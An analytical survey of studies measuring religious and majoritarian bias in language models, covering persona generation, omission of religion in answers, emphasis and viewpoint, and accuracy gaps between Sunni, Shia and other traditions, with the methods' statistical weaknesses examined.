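Studies of invented people show that models do not always default to the largest religion. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) asked four models from 2024 for 200-word descriptions of people. The prompt gave either a name or a group, such as "a Hispanic man", and asked the model to choose one of five religions or "unaffiliated". Most of the invented people were Christian or unaffiliated. Given popular American men's names, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini made 53.6% of the people Christian and 43.4% unaffiliated. For women's names, the figures were 86.4% and 12.8%.

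The exceptions followed stereotypes about particular groups. When the prompt described someone as Asian, GPT-4o mini chose Buddhist 98% of the time and never chose Christian, although Christians outnumber Buddhists among Asian Americans. All four models chose Jewish for 72 to 82% of people with distinctively White names. The choice of names may explain this. The researchers picked names from New York City birth records that were most specific to one ethnic group, and names found almost only among White New Yorkers may well include many traditional Jewish ones.

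To summarise the results, Wang and colleagues calculated a deviation score:

deviation score = number of significant differences from US figures / number of tests

For religion, the score ranged from 0.25 to 0.54. It is hard to interpret because it depends on sample size as well as bias. Most groups had only 50 descriptions. Zero Muslims in 50 descriptions would not differ significantly from a population that is 1% Muslim, but zero in 5,000 would. The list of options also matters. Sikhism was not an option, for example, and offering Buddhism as one of six choices may have made it more likely to be chosen.

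Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, gave models answers to a personality questionnaire and asked them to imagine the person who had filled it in. GPT-4o made about 85% of these people agnostic and 13% Christian, while the older GPT-3.5 made 91% agnostic and 4% Christian. Neither result matches any country's census. When the researchers changed the answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait linked to aggression and nonconformity, GPT-4o made none of the people Christian. A prompt can therefore influence which religion a model chooses without mentioning religion, which makes it hard to find a prompt that leaves the choice open.

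### What happens with newer models

GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old, and nobody seems to have repeated the Indian stories test on current models. The closest work is *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. *Who Should Be Generated?* collected 51,840 short English texts about doctors, nurses, engineers, teachers, chief executives and cleaners in 12 countries or regions, including India.

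When the prompt did not ask for a religion, the models hardly ever stated one. For every model, the typical combination of country, job and text format produced no stated religion in 30 attempts. The researchers did not allow their coding software to infer religion from names, food or other cultural clues, so it would have recorded no religion for a teacher who lights a lamp in a temple. The coders of the Indian stories would have called that teacher Hindu. The result therefore cannot show whether the models had stopped implying religion.

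The researchers therefore used a second prompt, which required each text to state the character's gender, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. They compared the results with population figures using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ)

Here q is the output share, p is the reference share and m is the average of the two. The result is 0 when the distributions match and 1 when they have no group in common. The 100 wedding stories in the table above would score 0.02. If all 100 weddings were Hindu, the stories would score 0.11.

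For religion, the six models scored between 0.23 and 0.34 on average across the 11 places with usable figures. A model that always chose each place's largest group, counting the unaffiliated as a group, would average about 0.19 by the same formula and population figures. All six models were further from the population than that, so in at least some places they must have over-represented a group other than the largest. The scores don't show which groups the models favoured.

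The prompt may be partly responsible, because asking for four identity labels at once could encourage a model to write about minorities. In a smaller experiment, Zheng and colleagues asked for religion either alone or with the other three labels. The mix of religions differed between the two prompts by 0.16 to 0.45 on the same scale, depending on the model. The wording of the prompt could affect the results as much as the choice of model.

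### The objection that a story has to be about someone

A single story cannot represent everybody, and a writer who doesn't know what the reader wants may reasonably choose a typical case. On this view, it is reasonable for a story about an Indian wedding to describe a Hindu one every time, because most Indian weddings are Hindu.

Zheng and colleagues evaluate how often each group appears across many stories. They agree that no single story is a mistake, since an invented character has no true religion for the model to get wrong. A publisher who commissions 50 wedding stories for Indian schoolbooks would get about seven Muslim weddings if the model matched India's population. If the model wrote about Muslims only 2% of the time, the publisher would get about one, even though each story looked sensible to an editor.

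The defence also works better for religion than for caste. A Hindu family is typical of India, but a General-caste family is not, because roughly two-thirds of Indians belong to other caste categories. Sometimes the models choose characters who are not typical by any obvious standard. When the researchers asked for a chief executive in the United States, between 77% and 100% of the characters were women, depending on the model. Women are 33% of actual chief executives and about half of the population.

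Scores also depend on the reference the stories are compared with. A model that made half of its chief executives women would match the population but not the profession. Zheng and colleagues used the population, arguing that a story set in a country represents its people and that copying today's workforce would need a separate justification. For religion, scoring the same stories against equal shares for every group instead of population shares changed the scores for individual combinations of place, job and format by 0.29 to 0.41 on average.

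Seth and colleagues argue that minorities should appear without users having to make the extra effort of asking for, say, a Muslim wedding by name. Users also may not know what to ask for. A child reading about Indian weddings for the first time may not know that Sikh weddings exist.

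## Measuring omission, emphasis and viewpoint

An answer to a question can cover several traditions, whereas a story about a wedding has to follow one. For example, a reply to someone who asks how to cope with a death could mention therapy, friends, prayer and mourning rites. Such an answer can still favour one group through what it omits, what it emphasises and whose viewpoint it takes.

### Omission

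To score omission, a researcher collects questions to which a group or perspective is relevant, gets an answer to each, and marks whether the answer mentions it. For a group g,

omission rate of g = 1 − (answers that mention g / all answers)

The arithmetic is easy. The hard part is deciding when a group is relevant, because every answer leaves out nearly everything.

*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* introduced the AllFaith Religious Representation Benchmark in May 2026, which applies this method to religion as a whole. The benchmark has 150 everyday questions that do not mention religion, such as "How can I get over my depression?" Most come from WildChat, a public collection of 837,989 conversations with ChatGPT. Software extracted about 1.2 million possible questions, which two language models and then human reviewers cut to 205. Religious and university partners supplied another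 138, for a pool of 343.

Of the final 150 questions, 109 came from WildChat, 26 from Latter-day Saint materials and 15 from Jewish, Protestant and Catholic contributors. No Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist organisation contributed any. The filtering instructions also told the language models to keep a question only if a strong answer would probably be incomplete without religion or spirituality, so the benchmark is built on the assumption that leaving these out is a shortcoming.

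The researchers asked each of 27 models every question once. An LLM judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored the answers from 0 (no religion) to 4 (mostly religious). The researchers then turned every score above 0 into 1, so a passing mention of a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader counted as much as a mostly religious answer. The mean was 0.084, so religion came up in about 340 of the 4,050 answers.

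They also surveyed 1,125 Americans, who each rated ten questions from the pool on whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). The average was around 3, or "maybe". More religious people gave higher ratings, but even non-religious people gave moderate ones. The correlation between people's ratings and the models' scores was only 0.26, so the models did not reliably mention religion where people most expected it.

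Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* gives the results for three topics:

| Topic | People expected religion | Models mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Ethics | 45% | 5% |

These figures help resolve a contradiction in the paper. According to its abstract and discussion, models rarely mention religion when answering questions about grief, compared with abstract questions about death or truth, but its results section describes grief as one of the higher-scoring topics. Axios reported that the models' rates ranged from 5% to 16% across topics, which puts grief at the top. The discussion may be based on an older set of categories, because its labels do not match the benchmark's nine themes.

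The figures are an imperfect check. They cover 14 models, the same number given in the announcement by BYU, the university leading the project, and the benchmark has only ten questions about grief. Still, they undercut the paper's claim that models treat religion as a philosophical topic and neglect it as a practical resource. Models mentioned religion less often than people expected on every topic, but apparently more often for grief than for ethics.

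### Why the gap is hard to interpret

The researchers chose the 150 questions with the greatest mismatch between people's expectations and the models' answers. This makes the benchmark good for finding answers that omit religion but bad for estimating how common they are. If the models had mentioned religion in 40% of their answers to the 193 discarded questions, their rate for the whole pool would be 26%, about three times the published figure.

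Choosing the largest mismatches also favours chance results. Each question received only 32 or 33 ratings, so where opinion is evenly split, the 95% margin of error is about 17 percentage points. A question whose raters happened to be unusually keen on religion was more likely to be selected. A new survey on the same 150 questions would probably find a smaller gap.

Another difference is that people in the survey rated what they would expect to hear, while the judge in the model test scored what the models wrote. The survey instructions described questions that might come up "between two ordinary people" and did not mention AI. Someone could expect a friend to talk about God without wanting a chatbot to do so. Pew Research Center found that 73% of Americans think AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. But advice about faith is narrower than advice about grief,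 and 46% accepted at least a small role for AI in mental health support.

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the 59% for grief describes people's ratings and the 16% describes answers. If everyone thought religion had an even chance of coming up, they might all choose "maybe". A researcher who counted "maybe" as an expectation would then report that 100% of people expect religion, even though a model that mentioned it half the time would match their beliefs perfectly. The paper does something similar when it says people expected religious content for questions with an average rating of 3 or more.

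The benchmark's biggest problem for measuring majoritarian bias is that it gives credit for mentioning any religion. On slides for an interfaith meeting, CEFE-AI (2026) showed a long answer about happiness that received the top score of 5.0. The judge's reason was that it mentioned Buddhism, which appears alongside Stoicism in half a sentence. A model that referred every user to a pastor would get a perfect score while treating Christianity as the only religion.

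A separate omission rate for each religion would show which religions a model leaves out. Suppose 20 of 100 answers mention a religion: 17 mention only Christianity, two only Buddhism and one only Islam. The benchmark would give the model 0.20, the share of answers that mention any religion. The omission rates would be 83% for Christianity, 98% for Buddhism, 99% for Islam and 100% for every other religion. The judge would only need to label each answer with the religion it mentions, using an extra category for general phrases such as "your faith community".

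The score also depends on what counts as religion. In one of the paper's examples, an answer to someone who regrets a year of mistakes suggests talking to "a therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor" but scored zero. The paper counts meditation as a religious practice, but the judge's instructions list only prayer, repentance and the study of holy texts. Because only 8% of answers earn credit, a few borderline decisions can change the score noticeably.

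### The case for leaving religion out

Another of the paper's examples is "How old is the universe?" OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 13.8 billion years, explained the evidence and scored zero. The paper's criticism is that the answer did not mention creation narratives or the debate between religion and cosmology. Many people, including many believers, would consider the answer complete.

The broader case for restraint is that religious content always comes from a particular religion. DZ Kalman, who interviewed the benchmark's lead researcher, David Wingate, for Sinai and Synapses, said the typical approach in Silicon Valley is to leave religion out until a user mentions being Catholic, Jewish or Latter-day Saint. Users who want religion do ask for it, and The Christian Post reported roughly 70 million such requests a week.

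Models can also respond to a request for a religious viewpoint. Graham and Noble (2026), in *Benchmark Chrétien de l’IA 2026*, tested 46 models for a French-language evangelical organisation and found that scores on ethical questions changed significantly when the prompt added "according to Christianity". A default answer that omits religion therefore doesn't show that the model is unable to discuss it.

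Wingate replies that secular advice is not neutral either, but he doesn't want religion in every answer. He would be satisfied with a closing sentence that offers religious perspectives to anyone who wants them. The paper also suggests that a model could ask whether the user wants religious guidance.

He adds that the published guidelines for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models hardly mention religion, so the models' silence about it is probably a by-product of training. He would prefer a deliberate policy, even one he disagreed with. He also argues that a religious community can put a lonely person in touch with other people, while a chatbot may keep them talking to it.

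These last two arguments are weak because a default that nobody planned can still be sensible, and loneliness is as much a reason to recommend a choir as a church. The closing sentence would be easy to add, though the developer would still have to decide which religions to name. Religious groups also disagree about what they want. Graham and Noble call pluralism an unhelpful default for basic questions of theology and ethics, whereas the AllFaith benchmark gives full credit to an answer that lists five faiths in passing.

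Both sides are arguing about default answers. Wingate compares the benchmark to a visitor asking for help from a librarian who knows nothing about them. He thinks that once a chatbot knows a user is Jewish, the better question is whether it gives a good Jewish answer. At the time of the interview, he had not rerun the benchmark on newer models.

### Emphasis

The AllFaith judge scored how much religion each answer contained, but the researchers then converted the scores to zeros and ones, so an answer with one line about prayer counted the same as an answer devoted to prayer. Measures of emphasis keep that difference by recording how much of each answer is about each group.

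Suppose someone asks "What are the marriage customs of India?" and a model gives this invented answer:

> In an Indian wedding, the couple walks around a sacred fire seven times while a priest recites Sanskrit verses. The groom ties a necklace called a mangalsutra around the bride's neck and puts red powder in her hair. Relatives celebrate for several days with music, henna and food. Some communities do things differently. Muslims, for example, sign a contract called a nikahnama, and Sikhs have their own ceremony.

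The answer has 68 words. The sentences about relatives and "some communities" do not refer to any one religion, which leaves 53 words to divide among the groups. A group's word share is the number of words about it divided by the number of words about all groups.

| | Hindus | Muslims | Sikhs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 38 | 9 | 6 |
| Word share | 72% | 17% | 11% |
| Position of first word | 1 | 54 | 64 |
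| Practices described | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Presented as | the rule | an exception | an exception |

The answer appears to give minorities more words than their share of the population would warrant. Hindus are about 80% of India's population but get 72% of the words, while Sikhs are about 2% and get 11%. If the reference distribution were equal shares, Hindus would have more than twice their share. The result also depends on how the coder assigns sentences. The sentence about relatives continues a description of a Hindu wedding, and assigning it to Hindus would raise their share to 76%.

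Order can be scored as

position score = 1 − (k − 1) / N

where k is the position of the first word about the group and N is the length of the answer. Hindus score 1, Muslims 0.22 and Sikhs 0.07. One answer proves little, because some group has to come first, and Hindus, Muslims and Sikhs are also in alphabetical order here. If Hindus still came first in 98 of 100 answers, including those where the model listed the other groups in varying order, the alphabet would be a poor explanation.

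To measure detail, a coder counts the concrete practices that a reader could learn from the answer. There are four for Hindus: circling the fire, the Sanskrit verses, the necklace and the red powder. There is one for Muslims, the contract, and none for Sikhs, because a reader learns from "their own ceremony" only that a ceremony exists. Word share conceals this failure, since the six words about Sikhs made their share look high.

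The last row of the table most closely matches the definition of majoritarian bias. The answer presents the Hindu rite as "an Indian wedding" and never uses the word "Hindu". It names Muslims and Sikhs, but only as communities that "do things differently". For each group, a coder can record whether the answer presents its customs as the rule, as one tradition among several, or as an exception. The measure is the percentage of answers in which each group gets each label.

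Replacing "an Indian wedding" with "a Hindu wedding" would correct the most misleading phrase without changing any number in the table. Software that searched for the names of religions would miss the problem, because it would find Muslims and Sikhs in the original answer and report that the model had left out Hindus.

### Writing as an insider or an outsider

A phrase like "do things differently" also suggests whether the writer belongs to the group being described. *InsideOut* (Wan, Chen and Chang, 2025) measured this by asking models to write interviews in which a journalist talks to someone about their culture. The journalist can speak as an insider ("How have our weddings changed?") or as an outsider ("What is a wedding like in your culture?").

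They wrote 400 prompts for each of ten countries by combining four templates, four local names, five ages and five occupations. An LLM judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, then decided whether the interviewer's language suggested someone from outside the interviewee's culture. The basic measure is the cultural externality percentage, or CEP:

CEP = 100 × outsider scripts / all scripts

The results below are for OpenAI's GPT-4o and the average of all five models in the study, with the lowest and highest models in the last column.

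| Country | GPT-4o | Five-model average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7% | 11% | 5–21% |
| India | 51% | 36% | 19–51% |
| China | 42% | 47% | 42–52% |
| Pakistan | 47% | 48% | 42–59% |
| Russia | 62% | 53% | 42–62% |
| United Arab Emirates | 62% | 59% | 49–67% |
| Mexico | 57% | 61% | 57–64% |
| Cuba | 70% | 61% | 52–70% |
| Zambia | 60% | 61% | 53–68% |
| Papua New Guinea | 73% | 83% | 73–94% |

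Two further formulas summarise each model. The cultural alignment gap is the difference between the American CEP and the average of the other nine. For GPT-4o this is 6.5 − 58.2 = −51.7 percentage points, which the paper reports without the minus sign. The cultural perspective deviation is the standard deviation of the ten percentages:

CPD = √( Σ (CEP of each country − average CEP)² / n )

With n = 10, the formula gives 18.0 for GPT-4o. The paper reports 18.9, the result of dividing by n − 1, which is also a common convention. A model with the same CEP for every country would score zero on both measures.

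All five models show a large American advantage, but the insider viewpoint they take on the United States apparently doesn't extend to Christian countries in general. They wrote as outsiders more often about Mexico, Zambia and Papua New Guinea, which are mostly Christian, than about Pakistan, which is mostly Muslim.

The scripts also differed in vocabulary. Distinctive words included "inclusion", "individualism" and "systemic" for the United States, "piety", "dynasty" and "lantern" for China, and "tribes", "feathers" and "ceremonial" for Papua New Guinea. Even a polite interviewer can ask Americans for their opinions while asking people from other countries about their traditions.

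The prompts may explain part of the gap. Some describe the writer as a "news correspondent" or ask for "on-the-ground" interviews, which could suggest a foreign reporter. The prompts are also in English, and an English-speaking journalist in Mexico is more likely to be a visitor than one in Ohio. Running the Mexican prompts in Spanish would help separate a preference for American culture from a reasonable guess that the reporter is American.

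The labels are also uncertain. Two students who checked 100 scripts agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected from chance. Their kappa with the judge was 0.53. Random labeling errors would tend to shrink the American gap, but a judge biased toward treating American speech as normal could widen it. All the models except GPT-4o had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for today's leading models.

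Wan and colleagues also tried to reduce the gap. Giving ChatGPT relevant pages from Wikipedia or Reddit did not help, which suggests that the outsider's voice does not come simply from a lack of facts. Giving models explicit rules about fair interviewing helped, and so did having them criticise and rewrite their own scripts. In one test, self-criticism cut GPT-4o's alignment gap from 56 points to 13.

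However, it did so mainly by making the American scripts sound foreign too. The outsider share rose from 0% to 72% for the United States and from 43% to 80% for China. Writing about every culture as an outsider may suit a journalist, but it would be a strange goal for a chatbot helping a Zambian write a wedding speech. Reports of the gap should therefore always include the percentages behind it.

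### Religious framing in financial advice

Every InsideOut prompt named a country. Khan, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Becomes Bias*, named religions instead and tested whether this changed the language of financial advice. In 2025, they asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok for short emails from a financial adviser to a client about buying global stocks, a house or life insurance. The adviser and the client could each be Christian, Muslim, Hindu or of no stated religion, giving 16 pairings. Three researchers ran every prompt on every model, producing 432 emails.

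The researchers coded an email as explicitly religious if it used terms such as "halal", "dharma" or "stewardship", or quoted scripture. Softer phrases, such as "growing blessings", counted as implicitly religious. 15% of ChatGPT's emails, 13% of Gemini's and 18% of Grok's had no religious framing.

Those percentages mostly reflect how the models respond to a religious cue, because 15 of the 16 pairings named a religion. When the prompt named none, none of the 27 emails had religious framing, compared with about nine in ten of the other 405. This fits the AllFaith result, where the models rarely mentioned religion without a cue, but a single word such as "Muslim" was usually enough to bring it in.

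The most awkward emails were from a religious adviser to a client whose religion the prompt did not specify. In 21 of 27 combinations of model, decision and adviser's religion, the advice drew on the adviser's faith. Khan and colleagues sometimes call these clients "non-religious", but the prompt described them only as "a financial client". The model may have treated the client as sharing the adviser's faith, or it may have given the adviser a personal voice.

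The model may also have used the word "Muslim" because it was the only distinctive detail in the prompt. An email from "a left-handed financial adviser" would be a useful control. If the model worked left-handedness into its advice about life insurance, the problem would be a general habit of overusing details, not just religious ones.

The models used Islamic terms such as "Sharia-compliant" more often and more fluently than Hindu ones such as "Grihastha", the stage of life devoted to the household. Khan and colleagues suggest that the training data contains more about Islamic finance. This is plausible because Islamic finance is an industry with its own products and a ban on interest. A Muslim client may therefore need to know whether an investment complies with Sharia, and a count of religious terms cannot distinguish such useful information from terms added as decoration.

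A difference in tone comes closer to majoritarian bias. The emails tended to address Muslim and Hindu clients deferentially, with phrases such as "you may wish to consider". They were more direct with Christian clients and clients with no stated religion, using "you should" more often. If this pattern is real, the models treated Christians much like clients with no stated religion, but treated Muslims and Hindus as needing special handling. However, the evidence rests on interpretive coding that ChatGPT, one of the models under test, helped to produce. A stronger test would be to remove religious words from the emails, shuffle the emails, and have people who do not know the client's religion rate how direct each one is.

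## Comparing accuracy between religions and between their branches

Suppose a Muslim asks a chatbot whether to say the funeral prayer for someone whose body is in another country. A test can check what each tradition teaches about this prayer, though not whether God wants it. Of the four main schools of Sunni law, the Hanafi and Maliki schools do not prescribe a funeral prayer for an absent person, while the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools do. A question about the Hanafi ruling therefore has a correct answer, and a model that gives the Shafi'i ruling has made a mistake. If the question doesn't name a school, either ruling could be right.

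Test writers have to decide how to grade such disagreements. According to *SAHM* (2026), a benchmark for Arabic and Islamic finance, the schools disagree significantly on 14.4% of its Islamic finance items, and on 22% of those about zakat, the obligatory alms. The grading accepts any legitimate ruling. This is fair to a model that follows a small school, but a model that always gave the largest school's ruling would also get full marks, so the score can't be used to detect majoritarian bias.

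Test writers can also treat the majority as the norm in the answer key. Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues (2026), in *IslamicMMLU*, wrote 10,013 multiple-choice questions in Arabic about the Quran, Islamic law and the recorded sayings of Muhammad. The questions about sayings use the six collections that Sunnis consider most reliable, although Shias use other books, and the questions about law cover only the four Sunni schools. For now, a high score mostly means that a model knows Sunni Islam. The researchers acknowledge the Sunni focus of these questions and plan to add Shia law.

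### Matching the questions and counting refusals

The accuracy gap is the difference in a model's error rate between comparable questions about two groups:

accuracy gap = error rate for group B − error rate for group A

If a model gets 10% of questions about Sunni law wrong and 30% of questions about Shia law, the gap is 20 percentage points. This is evidence of bias only if the two sets of questions are equally hard, which is difficult to judge in advance. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 718 items from four Sunni and three Shia schools of law. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 90% right on one task and 40% on another, although the researchers had rated both as low in complexity. Suppose 80% of the questions about one school came from the easier task and the rest from the harder one, and the proportions were reversed for another school. GPT-5 would score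 80% on the first school and 50% on the second, even if it knew both equally well.

The best solution is to ask the same question about every group, as with the funeral prayer. Where this is impossible, researchers can at least compare questions of the same format and level. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026) grades its questions by how much scholarship they require. At a given level, some questions are multiple choice, some include a source passage, and some have neither answer choices nor a passage.

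Refusals need a column of their own. Here are invented results for 100 questions about each branch:

| | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunni law | 72 | 18 | 10 |
| Shia law | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The model is right on 80% of the questions it answers for both branches, but it refuses more questions about Shia law. As a result, it makes fewer mistakes about Shia law but gives Shia users a correct answer much less often. A report could make the model look biased against Sunnis by giving only the error rate, biased against Shias by giving only the share of all questions answered correctly, or fair by giving only the accuracy on answered questions. Elmahjub and colleagues record refusals separately and consider them better than wrong answers, because an invented ruling can mislead someone about a religious duty.

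### Four schools of Sunni law

*Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) introduces FiqhQA, the closest thing to a matched test. Its 120 questions about worship, marriage and divorce are based on a Kuwaiti encyclopedia of Islamic law. The researchers asked each one for all four Sunni schools in both English and Arabic, for a total of 960 questions. The table gives the percentage of fully correct answers for the three best models. Fanar is a model from Qatar that specialises in Arabic.

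| Model and language | Hanafi | Hanbali | Shafi'i | Maliki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 56% | 49% | 41% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, English | 50% | 42% | 36% | 34% |
| Fanar, English | 35% | 35% | 42% | 35% |
| GPT-4o, Arabic | 30% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Arabic | 31% | 26% | 28% | 17% |
| Fanar, Arabic | 31% | 29% | 28% | 23% |

If anything short of a fully correct answer counts as an error, GPT-4o's gap between Hanafi and Maliki law in English is 19 points. The 95% margin for a difference between two shares is approximately

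1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂)

With 120 questions per school, the margin of error is 12 points, so the true gap probably lies between 7 and 31 points. If only completely wrong answers count as errors, the gap shrinks to 13 points, with error rates of 10% for Hanafi law and 23% for Maliki law. Atif and colleagues write that Gemini did not show GPT-4o's disparity, but their figures show a 16-point gap for Gemini in English.

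The researchers suggest that the web contains more Hanafi material, which would fit a simple majority effect, since the Hanafi school has the most followers. But the Hanbali school, usually considered the smallest of the four, came second for both GPT-4o and Gemini in English. The answer key might also contribute, because the researchers know Hanafi law best and corrected several entries in the dataset, so the Hanafi reference answers may contain fewer errors than the rest. Errors in the answer key can't easily explain why GPT-4o's gap nearly vanished in Arabic, where the questions have the same content.

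The test also relied on GPT-4o, one of the models being tested, to write the question-and-answer pairs from the encyclopedia's text, translate them into English and grade all the models' answers. People checked the questions and a tenth of the grades, but GPT-4o's five-point lead over Gemini in English is still somewhat suspect. It is less obvious how GPT-4o's multiple roles would favour one school of religious law over another.

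IslamicMMLU gives a different ranking of the schools. On its Arabic multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o scored 76% on Hanafi law, 77% on Maliki, 78% on Shafi'i and 84% on Hanbali. The averages across all 26 models are 73%, 73%, 75% and 77% in the same order. Hanbali, the smallest school, has the highest scores, and Hanafi, the largest, is at the bottom. The questions differ from school to school, so differences in difficulty could explain gaps of a few points. Still, the two tests together give little reason to think that models generally know the bigger schools better.

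Atif and colleagues also tested whether the three best models would reply "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer. They told each model to do so if it had the slightest doubt, and warned that it would go to jail for a mistake. Gemini refused to answer 90% of the Arabic questions, and got about 9% right and 1% wrong. In English, it refused only 20% and got about 40% wrong, while GPT-4o never refused and got about 45% wrong. With a sterner prompt, GPT-4o refused 38% of the Arabic questions but still got 30% wrong.

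This experiment used only 12 questions per school in each language, and the researchers report the results for all schools together. The results therefore wouldn't show whether a model refused questions about Maliki law more often than questions about Hanafi law. The models are also old. On the law questions in IslamicMMLU, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 89%, compared with GPT-4o's 79%.

### Four religions in English and Bengali

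*Is Lying Only Sinful in Islam?* (Hossain, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) compares religions instead of branches. Its dataset, BRAND, contains 2,417 norms from Islam, Hinduism, Christianity and Buddhism, each in Bengali and English. ChatGPT and DeepSeek generated about 70% of the norms, and two people with master's degrees in religion and culture reviewed them all.

In one test, the researchers gave five models a norm that belongs to a single religion and asked them to name the religion. These are the percentages correct for two of the models:

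| Model and language | Islam | Hinduism | Christianity | Buddhism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, Bengali | 98.7% | 72.9% | 58.6% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3 70B, English | 96.1% | 84.6% | 73.6% | 75.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B, Bengali | 98.9% | 59.3% | 50.2% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B, English | 85.0% | 71.0% | 94.2% | 63.6% |

The models score highest on Islam, at least in Bengali, but this may be partly because they give that answer too often. A model that answered "Islam" every time would score 100% on Islam and zero on everything else, so one also has to check how often the answer "Islam" is right. The researchers' figures imply that, in Bengali, Llama correctly labelled about 448 norms as Islamic but also gave that label to about 124 Hindu norms and 131 Christian ones. Allowing for some Buddhist norms as well, Llama's answer "Islam" was right only 59 to 64% of the time.

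The apparent superior knowledge of Islam is therefore partly a tendency to guess Islam, the majority religion among Bengali speakers. Hossain and colleagues found a similar tendency with 777 norms that several religions share, where the correct answer was "general". In Bengali, Gemma wrongly assigned 93 of these norms to a single religion, choosing Islam for 83 of them. In English, it wrongly assigned 276, choosing Christianity for 200. In each language, most of the errors favoured the religion most closely associated with that language.

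Some of the other percentages are based on very few errors. Gemini 2.0 Flash misclassified only seven general norms in Bengali, so the 57% it assigned to Islam amounts to four norms. It assigned none of the seven to Buddhism, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the model has learned to exclude Buddhism. However, a model that picked among the four religions at random would also never choose Buddhism in 13% of such sets of seven. Chance is a less likely explanation for the results of Mistral Saba in Bengali and Qwen 3 in English, which each made 24 mistakes without choosing Buddhism once.

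Another BRAND test comes closer to measuring knowledge. The models were given a norm and its religion and had to classify the norm as encouraged, merely permitted or discouraged by that religion. They were very bad at recognising permitted norms. In English, Llama classified 8% of these correctly, compared with 88% of encouraged norms and 88% of discouraged ones.

This makes it hard to compare religions, because 77% of the specifically Islamic norms are encouraged practices, compared with 44% of the Christian ones. Even if Llama's accuracy on each label were the same for both religions, it would score about 79% on Islam and 57% on Christianity, a 22-point gap caused entirely by the choice of questions.

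Recognising a rule as Islamic also requires much less knowledge than understanding Islam. *BIICK-Bench*, which Umar Hasan presented in 2025, has 50 multiple-choice questions in Bengali about basic Islamic beliefs. Fourteen open models with 2.5 to 8 billion parameters scored between 0% and 64%. A score of zero is worse than guessing, so it may mean that a model failed to give answers the grading software could read. The test covers only Islam, so it cannot compare accuracy between religions, but the scores suggest that Bengali-speaking Muslims benefit little from Islam being a model's most frequent guess.

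### Judaism and other traditions

Research on models' accuracy about religion covers some religions more than others. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) reviews benchmarks that test religious knowledge, and all three of its examples are about Islam. There appears to be no published test of Jewish law comparable to FiqhQA. BRAND covers Hinduism and Buddhism but treats each as a single tradition, and it includes neither Sikhism nor any indigenous religion.

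FaithfulBench covers Judaism, Buddhism, Taoism, Sunni Islam, three branches of Christianity and, for comparison, secular philosophy. It measures the quality of advice to believers, not factual accuracy. The researchers gave five models 555 personal dilemmas and had a simulated user argue against the advice. Two LLM judges then scored each conversation from −1 (advice that goes against the user's tradition) to +1 (advice that a wise member of that tradition would endorse).

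When the user did not mention a religion, the average score was +0.45 for Buddhism, Taoism and secular philosophy, and +0.10 for Judaism, Protestantism and Eastern Christianity. Catholicism and Sunni Islam, which have the most followers of the traditions tested, scored lowest, at −0.03. One line stating the user's faith raised the score for these two to +0.40, and a one-page guide to the tradition raised it to +0.71.

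Kadous and colleagues attribute the low scores to a tendency to answer like a secular counsellor, which clashes most with religions that have many binding rules. In one conversation, a Muslim employee planned to miss Friday prayers for a weekly meeting. The model correctly explained that the Friday prayer is a congregational obligation, but then called skipping it a "strategic choice". An accuracy test would have marked the explanation correct without assessing the advice.

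The ranking of traditions is less reliable than the finding on the effect of stating the user's faith, because the dilemmas differ in content and number between traditions, with 140 for Sunni Islam and 48 for Judaism. The researchers also acknowledge that the grading instructions may be stricter for Sunni Islam than for Eastern Christianity.

Protestantism was especially hard to test because its denominations interpret the same Bible differently. The first version of the test used one set of dilemmas and one guide for six denominational families. Even with the guide, scores ranged from +0.32 for Methodist dilemmas to +0.79 for Lutheran ones. The researchers concluded that this version was measuring which denomination the guide resembled, and abandoned it.

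The replacement question set began as 50 pastoral questions, which a language model answered from the documents of each of seven Protestant traditions. The seven answers gave the same practical advice on 78% of the questions and disagreed in substance on 16%. The final set contains 36 of the questions on which the advice was the same. This selection makes grading possible, but it removes the questions on which a model could favour one denomination over another.

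### Making a model choose between Sunni and Shia answers

Questions in an accuracy test name the branch they are about. A forced-choice test instead has the model choose between answers that are each correct for a different branch, without saying which branch is meant. The model's choices over many questions show which branch it tends to treat as the norm.

*SectEval* (Maheshwari, Gajkeshwar and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 models in Hindi and English on 88 questions, each with one Sunni and one Shia answer. For example, one question asks for the correct position of the hands in Muslim prayer, and the model can choose open hands, the Shia answer, or folded hands, the Sunni answer. GPT-4o chose the Shia answer 51.9% of the time in English but the Sunni answer 55.8% of the time in Hindi. The researchers conclude that users could get completely different religious advice just by changing languages.

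The numbers do not support this for GPT-4o. For a model that has no preference and answers 88 questions, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 88) = 0.104

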